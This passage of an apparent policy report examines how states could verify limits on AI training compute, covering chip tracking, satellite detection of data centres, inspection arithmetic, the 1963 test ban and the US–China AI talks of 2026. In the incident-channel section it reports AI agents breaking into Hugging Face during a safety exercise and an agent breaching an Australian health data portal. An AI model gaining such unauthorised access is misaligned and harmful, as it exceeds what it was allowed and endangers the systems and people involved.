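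| Location by timed signals | Design, and current chips may be insecure | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples of work | Pilot under construction | Medium | 1–5 years |
| flexHEG checks on workloads | Design and early research | Medium | 2–5 years |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews have precedents in other fields, and Baker and colleagues think governments could introduce them at short notice. They also expect that states could evade the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress.

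Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar overall judgement in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They find that states could not verify rules on data centre computation if they began today, but could after five years of serious work. They are more optimistic about simple devices outside the chip, which engineers might design, build and deploy in as little as several months. That may be realistic for a pilot. But Baker and colleagues think precise measurements across the whole industry might require a sensor or tap for every data centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

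Two groups had begun building test systems by mid-2026. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Both descriptions come from the builders themselves, and Amodo reports no results. Amodo's single rack is also a very small test for a system that would have to cover hundreds of thousands of chips in a hostile state.

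### Why better monitoring can prevent agreement

More inspection does not always make a treaty easier to conclude. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals keep paying for arms races that both would be better off avoiding. They argue that monitoring reassures the verifier but may also reveal weaknesses that the verifier could exploit in a war.

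Two states can agree only if the access needed to reassure the verifier would not leave the inspected state dangerously exposed. Coe and Vaynman argue that this condition often was not met, citing evidence from Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers was an easier case, because satellites could count silos without revealing how to destroy them.

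Military data centres are hard to check without exposing secrets. If the treaty exempted a site where a defence ministry used 10,000 H100s to analyse intelligence, the ministry could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP there in about three days, so a rival would insist on some access. Inspectors could then learn the site's location, see from power readings when activity rose before an operation, and perhaps read code that revealed intelligence sources. The location may be the least sensitive of these, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

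Bandwidth-limited pods are one possible compromise, because inspectors would examine cables and switches but no code. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a pod of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to exceed the limit, and the rival might accept that. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would need less than eight months, so the rival would probably demand evidence about the work itself. A lower cap therefore increases the evidence the rival requires, but the military's need for secrecy still prevents it from revealing more.

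Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors do not have to see both. They also propose research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could seal and monitor before the military moved them to undisclosed locations. They expect only limited verification of AI inside weapons, even after five years of work.

Re-running a training interval for verification requires the model's weights, code and data. Unlike a missile, a model can be stolen during an inspection by copying its weights. A leak could give a rival the capability the treaty was meant to control, and the company would lose exclusive control of an asset that may have cost billions of dollars to develop.

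### Designs that protect secrets

The main technical reply to Coe and Vaynman is to let computers examine the secrets and report only the conclusion. Harack and colleagues describe one such arrangement:

1. As the inspected state's data centre works, trusted hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix the contents of the data without revealing them.
2. The state later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have inspected and help to guard.
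3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, so the state cannot substitute a harmless model for the one it used.
4. The verifier's tests run on the data, and neither side sees the other's material.
5. Only a result leaves the building, such as "compliant" or "not compliant".

The verifier may also need to keep its tests secret. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass.

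The commitments could come from confidential computing on the AI chips or from new devices in the network. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated part of this with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks current confidential computing is probably adequate for commercial models, but would not trust it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

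The neutral data centre would rely more on physical security. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and operate the computers while the inspected state controls everything that leaves the building, including radio signals. A strict limit on outgoing data protects large secrets well, since copying a terabyte of weights at one megabyte a day would take about 2,700 years. But a valuable training technique might fit on a single page, so the inspected state would also have to check the content of outgoing messages.

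These designs reduce the access a verifier needs to code and weights. They do much less to hide where chips are, how many there are or how much power they use, because both sides have to inspect the hardware and keep monitoring it. The commitments are also incomplete if some chips can communicate without their traffic passing through the trusted devices. On present evidence, the designs look most promising for commercial data centres, where the weights are the main secret. At a military site, the hardware inspections could themselves be unacceptable.

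### What small membership changes

A treaty with fewer members has fewer governments to satisfy. Two states can inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, without first creating an international agency. A third-party inspectorate would take longer to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services, though it might seem more impartial. Two members can also divide the design of a flexHEG more easily than twenty could. Aarne and Petrie expect duplicate processors to be most practical when there are only two mutually suspicious blocs. Other countries could trust the device if they did not expect the two blocs to collude.

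A partial treaty may also leave fewer sites to inspect, especially if export controls keep chips concentrated in a few countries. But some of the most important sites may be outside the treaty. If only the United States and China joined, a chip's record would often have to begin at a TSMC plant in Taiwan, where inspectors would need the consent of authorities that had accepted no obligations. Members could instead record and test chips on arrival, but they would then have weaker evidence about what happened at the factory and how many chips went elsewhere.

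Rented compute is a bigger gap, because a company in a member state could rent chips from a data centre in a non-member and carry out a prohibited run there, even if every chip inside the member's territory passed inspection. The Institute for Progress's estimate of China's remote access to compute suggests how large this gap could be.

A treaty could require members to declare the compute their companies use anywhere in the world. Company accounts, payments to foreign cloud providers and interviews with staff would give inspectors some evidence. The provider's own records would be the best evidence, but a provider in a non-member state has no treaty duty to share them. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep chips in cooperative states. A member could also make reporting a condition of selling chips to a foreign provider, although that would not cover chips it had already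 sold or chips the provider bought from someone else.

Members could also check models brought in from abroad by requiring a verified training record for every large model run on declared chips. A company could then not openly import a model it had trained secretly abroad, but it could still run the model there and let customers in member states connect to it. Openly available models from non-members would lack such records too, so members would have to test them separately, exempt them or ban them from large data centres.

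Staff can move even more easily than computing work. A member's laboratory could send researchers to a foreign subsidiary or partner, where the treaty's whistleblower protections would not apply. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts capable of contributing to frontier AI or advanced chips. Members could require these experts to declare foreign employment and could interview them when they returned. These measures would show where people had worked, but a researcher advising a foreign team from home might leave no travel or employment record.

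## What members can learn about compute in non-member states

A state outside the treaty does not have to keep a chip registry, submit declarations or give members access to its data centres. Members still have good reason to monitor it, because a non-member that trains a model above the cap may create the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. Members may also be reluctant to keep limiting their own developers if they cannot tell how far the non-member has progressed.

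Scher and colleagues list the ways a coalition could locate existing chips: supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, state intelligence, open sources, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. In a non-member state, members cannot use mandatory reporting or challenge inspections, and they can rarely get the utility records that power monitoring needs. They have to rely on satellites, trade and financial records, intelligence agencies, and people who volunteer information.

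Members also have to keep looking for hidden compute in a non-member state for as long as it stays out of the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, points out that if a treaty controls all new chips, inspectors need to look for hidden capacity only when a state joins. A non-member makes no initial declaration and can go on acquiring chips.

### Sales and trade records

Members can look for chips, the buildings that house them, or both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on chips, because few companies make them and because distributed training may let several modest data centres train a model together. This advice is much more useful for non-members that buy their chips from companies in member states than for those that make their own.

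The best public attempt to trace chips is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates total sales from chip makers' earnings, analysts' research and press reports, then divides them among buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or about 78%, to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. All these figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, judging by Epoch AI's other totals.

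Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists small cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories among the "other" owners, so untraced chips are not necessarily secret. The "other" category is also sensitive to small errors because it is calculated by subtracting one large estimate from another. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in April 2026 that had inflated the category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the whole amount that Koopmanschap and Barten think might stay unexplained.

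They use the unexplained million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This bound is not reassuring, because at 40% utilisation a million H100s would perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest ban threshold anyone has proposed, in about a month. The same chips could instead fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

Members also cannot infer a chip's location from its owner. Epoch AI does not record the country in its ownership data, and it assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the developer using them. A member state can require cloud companies based there to identify their customers. ChinaTalk supports such a rule, arguing that the US government cannot otherwise know how China uses compute.

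Trade records can reveal shipments that sales figures leave out. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the difference would buy at most 100,000 H100s. Comparing customs records can show that goods probably crossed a border, but not who has them now. The method requires both customs services to publish their figures.

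The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a US–China agreement called Plan A, is more optimistic. It estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips using vendors' customer records and the conspicuous size of the largest data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But this assumes that both governments cooperate and send auditors, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes the group's modelling of covert projects as substantially uncertain. The untracked 1.5% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 300,000, enough for thirty sites of 10,000 each.

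### The evidence for a 10-megawatt floor

To learn where chips are, members have to find the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect unconcealed data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

Their argument depends mainly on cooling. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and a 10-megawatt site usually removes it with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such a site needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers looks odd from above. Smaller sites use more ordinary equipment:

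| Site size | Power | Usual cooling | Where else the same equipment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

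The one direct test used a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to sort satellite images into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the smallest data centre the classifier can reliably recognise could be anywhere in that range.

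The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the test included. If there were ten, the program could miss up to 26% of all such sites, at 95% confidence. If there were a hundred, the figure would be 3%. They do not give a false-alarm rate either. In a country with 50,000 large buildings, a program that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would give analysts 500 false alarms to check.

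Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge much of this weakness, listing their reliance on a single open-source analysis as a limitation. They note that it shows sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected, but does not show that smaller sites cannot. Intelligence agencies may have better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis also covers only specialised AI chips, so it would not reveal a cluster of consumer graphics cards.

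Other evidence suggests that searching a whole country is harder than classifying a picture of one building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and finds that analysts may not be able to pick out even these unless they already know where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts with leads such as news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other organisations' databases. For example, after a New York Times article mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

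Epoch AI had used this method to locate sites with about 46% of the world's AI compute by 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had earlier put its coverage at 15%. The increase is encouraging, but most of the sites it found are in the United States, where local governments publish permits and reporters can visit. A secretive non-member would offer far fewer leads. However, a government would have more people and better satellites than Epoch AI, a small organisation that concentrates on the largest sites.

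Not every large data centre has visible cooling. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. Until then, a site can be well above 10 megawatts and still lack the visible cooling that the detection argument depends on.

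### Other ways of detecting a site

Power records could in principle reveal a data centre, which draws a heavy and nearly constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, made with 70% confidence, of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have similar loads, so the size of the load does not identify an AI site. With a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses draw similar amounts of power. A non-member's utilities would also have to share their records, which is unlikely if the state wants to keep the site secret.

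Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but a non-member can bar them from its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm suspicions about a particular site but are impractical for searching a whole country. Intercepted internet traffic may show little, because the data that chips exchange in a distinctive pattern during training stays inside the site.

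Members may be able to learn more from thermal imaging. The Federation of American Scientists suggests studying heat from roofs, chillers and substations, and notes that SatVu, a commercial provider, launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres in March 2026. Nobody has yet shown how well thermal imaging would distinguish a data centre from other industrial buildings.

People may know about sites that no sensor detects. A treaty can't protect a whistleblower inside a state that has not joined, though members could protect those who leave. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so human sources become less useful at the same site sizes where physical detection does.

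### When a state conceals a site

All the estimates above assume that the owner is not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its sites, members cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They say that they have not investigated concealment enough and that the uncertainty is large.

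A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence when sites are well concealed. Suppose members think there is a 20% chance that a non-member has a secret site, and that their search would find an existing site 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If concealment reduces the success rate to 30%, the chance falls only to about 15%. Members have no public evidence on which success rate to assume, and intelligence agencies do not publish theirs.

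### How long an unseen site needs

A non-member does not violate the treaty by training above the cap, but members would still want advance warning. The table uses the same conversion as before (10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation) for sites that members have not found.

| Threshold | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 | Smallest site that could get there in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
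| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days | 80,000 |

The times would be about half as long if the developer used 8-bit arithmetic.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, is practically impossible to police from outside. A site with 80 chips could reach it within a year while drawing about as much power as a supermarket. At 10^26 FLOP, the smallest site that matters is close to the 10-megawatt floor. At 10^27, the level in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, a developer trying to reach the cap quickly would need around 80 megawatts. Members would have a good chance of detecting a site that size if the state did not conceal it, and some chance even if it did.

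A looser cap is therefore easier to police from outside, but it lets everyone, including members, train more powerful models. Policing also gets harder as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, then after about two years members will have to find sites a tenth as large.

Better chips make the problem worse because the floor is a limit on power and heat. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At that projected efficiency, a site at the 10-megawatt floor would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months instead of ten.

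Members have a much easier task if they only want to know whether a non-member is trying to match the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculates that, on current trends, the largest training run in two years could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 250 times the detection floor. Members would probably notice such a project during construction, and most data centres take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation. They could more easily miss a run just large enough to train an older frontier model, which may still be dangerous.

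### What a located site reveals

Analysts can estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its cooling equipment, though finding the site does not tell members what runs in it. The analysts multiply the number of cooling units by the capacity of each to estimate power, divide by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips, and multiply by the speed of each chip to get the total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 100,000 H100-equivalents, an error of up to that size means that reaching 10^27 FLOP could take anywhere from about 7 to 13 months.

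Larger mistakes are possible. Epoch AI's first estimate for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin was an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. In most cases they also have to infer the type of chip, usually from the owner's known purchases. That inference would be much weaker for a non-member state that makes its own chips or buys smuggled ones.

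Satellite images give firmer evidence about construction. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati company, announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists examined an image from earlier that month and found that parts of the foundations were still missing. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Members could use the same method to check whether a non-member was building faster or slower than it claimed.

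The images cannot show who uses the chips or for what. For the Omaha site, Epoch AI gives the location, power, likely chips and owner, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Google is a public company in an open society, and identifying the user of a government project in a closed society would be harder. Training and inference are also difficult to tell apart even with meters inside the building, which members do not have in a non-member state.

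If members find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in a non-member state, they can reasonably conclude that the state could train a model of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. That may be enough to justify closer surveillance or a decision about future chip sales. To conclude that the state is actually training such a model, they would need inside evidence, such as an intercepted document or a staff member's account, or evidence from a model the developer later released. Without it, they could mistake a large commercial inference service for a secret training project, or the reverse.

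## How an agreement between rivals builds confidence

Two rivals that join the same treaty can learn much more about each other than they could from outside it. If the treaty works, each gains confidence, meaning an evidence-based belief about what the other state is doing and is likely to do next. Trust that comes only from a friendly summit has little to support it if the leaders change their minds. Confidence does not require goodwill. The United States and the Soviet Union kept several arms agreements while each aimed thousands of warheads at the other.

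### Information, costly signals and crisis channels

Information is the most direct source of confidence. Under a compute treaty, it would come from chip registries, inspections, satellites and people who report violations.

States can also send costly signals of restraint, which are steps that would hurt a state planning to cheat more than one planning to comply. Letting foreign inspectors seal 50,000 chips might qualify, since a cheat would lose hardware it needed. A promise to obey the treaty does not qualify, because both kinds of state would make it. In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that rivals can reassure each other with such signals if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by faking them.

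The remaining source of confidence is a working crisis line, with agreed procedures, through which one state can explain an unexpected event before the other reacts. Agreements can fail by accident. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes how Germany and Britain both began the Second World War hoping to avoid bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off target and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. The paper also cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

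### A worked example

The earlier calculation for hidden sites in a non-member state ignored false alarms, which matter more between partners because a mistaken accusation can end the treaty. Suppose one member thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner is cheating. It carries out an inspection that would catch cheating 80% of the time and would wrongly accuse an honest partner 5% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

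| Result | 200 cheating partners | 800 honest partners | Chance that the partner is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| Alarm | 160 | 40 | 80% |

A clean result lowers the estimated chance that a party is cheating from 20% to 5%. If the inspection caught only 30% of cheating, 140 of the 200 cheats would pass, and a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 16%.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the general form:

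odds of cheating after a clean result = odds before × (chance that a cheat passes ÷ chance that an honest state passes)

In the example, a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.95 gives about 0.053, which is a 5% chance.

Whether a 5% or 16% chance of cheating is low enough depends on the stakes. If a member thinks staying in a treaty its partner is breaking would be nine times as bad as leaving one its partner is keeping, it should stay only while the chance of cheating is below 10%. Only the stronger inspection, which leaves a 5% chance, would therefore keep it in the treaty.

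Repeated inspections help if each has an independent chance of finding the violation. A second clean result from the stronger inspection would lower the estimated probability of cheating to about 1%. The weaker inspection would need five clean results in a row to lower it to 5%.

The same arithmetic shows why members need a crisis channel even when they trust each other. Once the chance of cheating has fallen to 5%, an alarm from the stronger inspection raises it to only about 46%, so the alarm is probably false. If the two states cannot talk, the accuser may leave the treaty over a faulty sensor. But if the accused state can offer an explanation, with evidence that an honest state could produce 90% of the time and a cheating state could fake 10% of the time, the chance of cheating drops to about 9%.

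The same rule applies to costly signals. If 60% of honest states would agree to seal their chips but only 10% of cheating states would, a state that agrees lowers its rival's estimate that it is cheating from 20% to 4%. Signing a declaration that both kinds of state would sign leaves the estimate at 20%.

All of these figures describe only the partner. An inspection of the partner would find no violation even if a non-member were training far above the cap.

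### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Rivals have used all three sources before, most clearly in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete ban in 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a very large series of explosions. The United States soon followed, and after that neither country would rely on an informal promise.

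Underground tests were the hardest to verify because seismometers could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate rather than a technical expert's calculation, and every visit was also an opportunity for spying.

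A cheat could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How useful this was depended on the geology, how hard the cavity was to build, and what other traces the work would leave, so the science left room for argument. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that opponents of a complete ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the evasion would be and what would happen to a state that got caught.

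The negotiators settled the matter by leaving out underground tests, which limited the ban to roughly what each side could already detect with its own national technical means. The treaty they signed in August 1963 therefore provides for no inspections. An American aircraft had picked up debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, and in October 1963 the United States launched the first of its Vela satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the later SALT and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties also relied on each state's own intelligence.

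Public pledges and direct communication also helped build confidence. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States gave up less than it might have, since it had finished a large atmospheric series the year before and could start again if the Soviet Union did. That month, the two governments also agreed to set up a direct communications link, the original hotline. Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the treaty by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, better detection and readiness to resume atmospheric testing. The American government's confidence in the treaty therefore came partly from its ability to respond if the Soviet Union cheated.

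France and China refused to join. President de Gaulle was building an independent French nuclear force and saw no reason to accept a rule that left the superpowers' arsenals intact. China called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve a nuclear monopoly, and exploded its first bomb in October 1964, 14 months after the signing. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Together they carried out more than 60 such tests after 1963.

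The original members stopped testing in the atmosphere, and radioactive carbon in the air peaked in the mid-1960s and then declined. But they moved their testing underground rather than reducing it. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about two-thirds of their nuclear tests after 1963. Some of these underground explosions leaked debris across borders, which the treaty forbade. The two governments exchanged complaints but stayed in the treaty.

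Historians disagree about what else the treaty changed. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats it as part of a larger settlement over Germany, in which West Germany stayed without nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union stopped threatening the Western position in Berlin. If he is right, the treaty reassured the Soviet Union mainly about West Germany, a state that had no nuclear weapons. Others emphasize what the superpowers failed to do next, and Vojtech Mastny asked in the subtitle of a 2008 article whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente. The testing record suggests that the treaty's direct effect on the arms race was modest, but it cannot settle the political question, because nobody knows how the superpowers would have behaved without the treaty.

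A compute treaty modeled on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would ban only training runs too large to hide. It would still permit much dangerous training, as the 1963 treaty did with nuclear testing.

### The US–China arrangements of 2026

The United States and China have begun with talks and crisis communication, and have not agreed to limit compute. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides did not discuss chip export controls. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would establish an AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations, and that they had already held a first session. The governments therefore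 did not need to create a new forum, but a breakdown in trade relations could now interrupt the AI talks too.

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one places the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese one "in" November.

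CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. A working group on that subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

These commitments are political, but the lack of a treaty may not matter much, because Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal status of an arms control agreement seems to have little effect on whether it succeeds. They give more weight to clarity, of which the incident channel has very little so far. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear what kinds of incident and notification were involved.

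Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Triolo suggested one trigger could be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

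The two thresholds would produce channels that cover different incidents. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Triolo's threshold would cover that incident, but Chan's might not unless the damage was serious. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. If the rule covered only access to systems in the United States and China, neither government would have to report that breach to the other.

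Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, called the dialogue a possible confidence-building measure, but thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. Bessent has suggested more ambitious topics for later talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*: responses to uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

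On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. In the same speech, described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned against illusions about their differences. Exchanging testing methods could improve safety in both countries even if neither trusted the other. But it would give little evidence about compliance with a compute cap, since a state can explain how it tests models without revealing which models it has.

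Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent went further the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

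Of those two formulas, a rule about every military decision could cover a missile defence system that fires automatically at incoming weapons, while a rule about major actions might exempt it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Outsiders would find compliance very difficult to check, because an officer who studies a machine's recommendation for an hour may produce the same visible result as one who approves it in a second. The word "major" is also a concern, because Lamberth and Scharre find that states in wartime have kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

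In a narrower precedent, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put the statement in writing.

| Arrangement | What the two sides have accepted | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Agenda and any duty to act on the results |
| Incident channel | To set up a channel | Which incidents count, how soon to report them, what to disclose |
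| Military crisis communication | To sign a memorandum | Its terms, including any on AI |
| Testing practices | An exchange that Bessent expects | Which models and tests, and whether results are included |
| Human control of military AI | An oral understanding, as Bessent described it | "Major", the human's role, and verification |

All five arrangements depend on talking. None gives either state the right to inspect anything, and none requires either to give anything up to signal restraint. If each government would have endorsed human control whatever its plans, the Shenzhen statements are weak evidence about those plans. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that in September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Humans could still make the command's major decisions, but its creation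 is unlikely to reassure Beijing by itself. Frudd also reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen without saying what they were.

The incident channel could still become valuable because it is cheap and each government has a direct interest in learning that an attack on its hospitals came from a runaway agent rather than the other's military. But a channel builds confidence only if the governments use it, and two months after the September summit its basic design was still undecided. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, which sounds more tentative than the White House's promise to establish one.

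The next AI exchange was due by the end of November, and Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said Xi plans to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### Monitoring for warning without a cap

Daley examines an agreement that would go well beyond a hotline without limiting AI. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a specified amount of compute on covered chips, and let the other side monitor it. The runs could be as large as each country liked.

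The scheme would work as follows:

1. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering.
2. A technical secretariat, which both states would govern, would receive a narrow set of those records.
3. The secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring.
4. If the evidence suggested a violation, it would request controlled access to the site.
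5. The two states would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow, such as more inspections or a loss of market access.

Each state would give up the chance to surprise the other. In return, it would have less reason to prepare for the worst. If Washington knew that no large Chinese training run was under way, it would not need to rush out its own model as a precaution.

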